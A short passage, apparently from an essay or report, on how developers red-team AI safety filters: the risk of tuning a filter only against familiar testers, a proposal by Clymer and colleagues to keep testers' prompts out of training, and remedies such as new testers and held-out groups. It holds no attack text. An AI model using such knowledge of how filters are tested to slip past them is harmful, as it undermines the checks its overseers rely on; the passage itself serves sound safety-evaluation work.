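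A developer that always hires the same testers may end up with a filter that stops those testers and few other attackers. Clymer and colleagues would keep testers' prompts out of the training data, except when they are used for the kind of repair the developer would also make after release. That exception is large, because every successful attack should lead to a repair. Bringing in new testers helps more, although skilled ones are scarce. The developer can also keep one group away from the filter until the final version is ready, and pay extra for methods nobody else has found.
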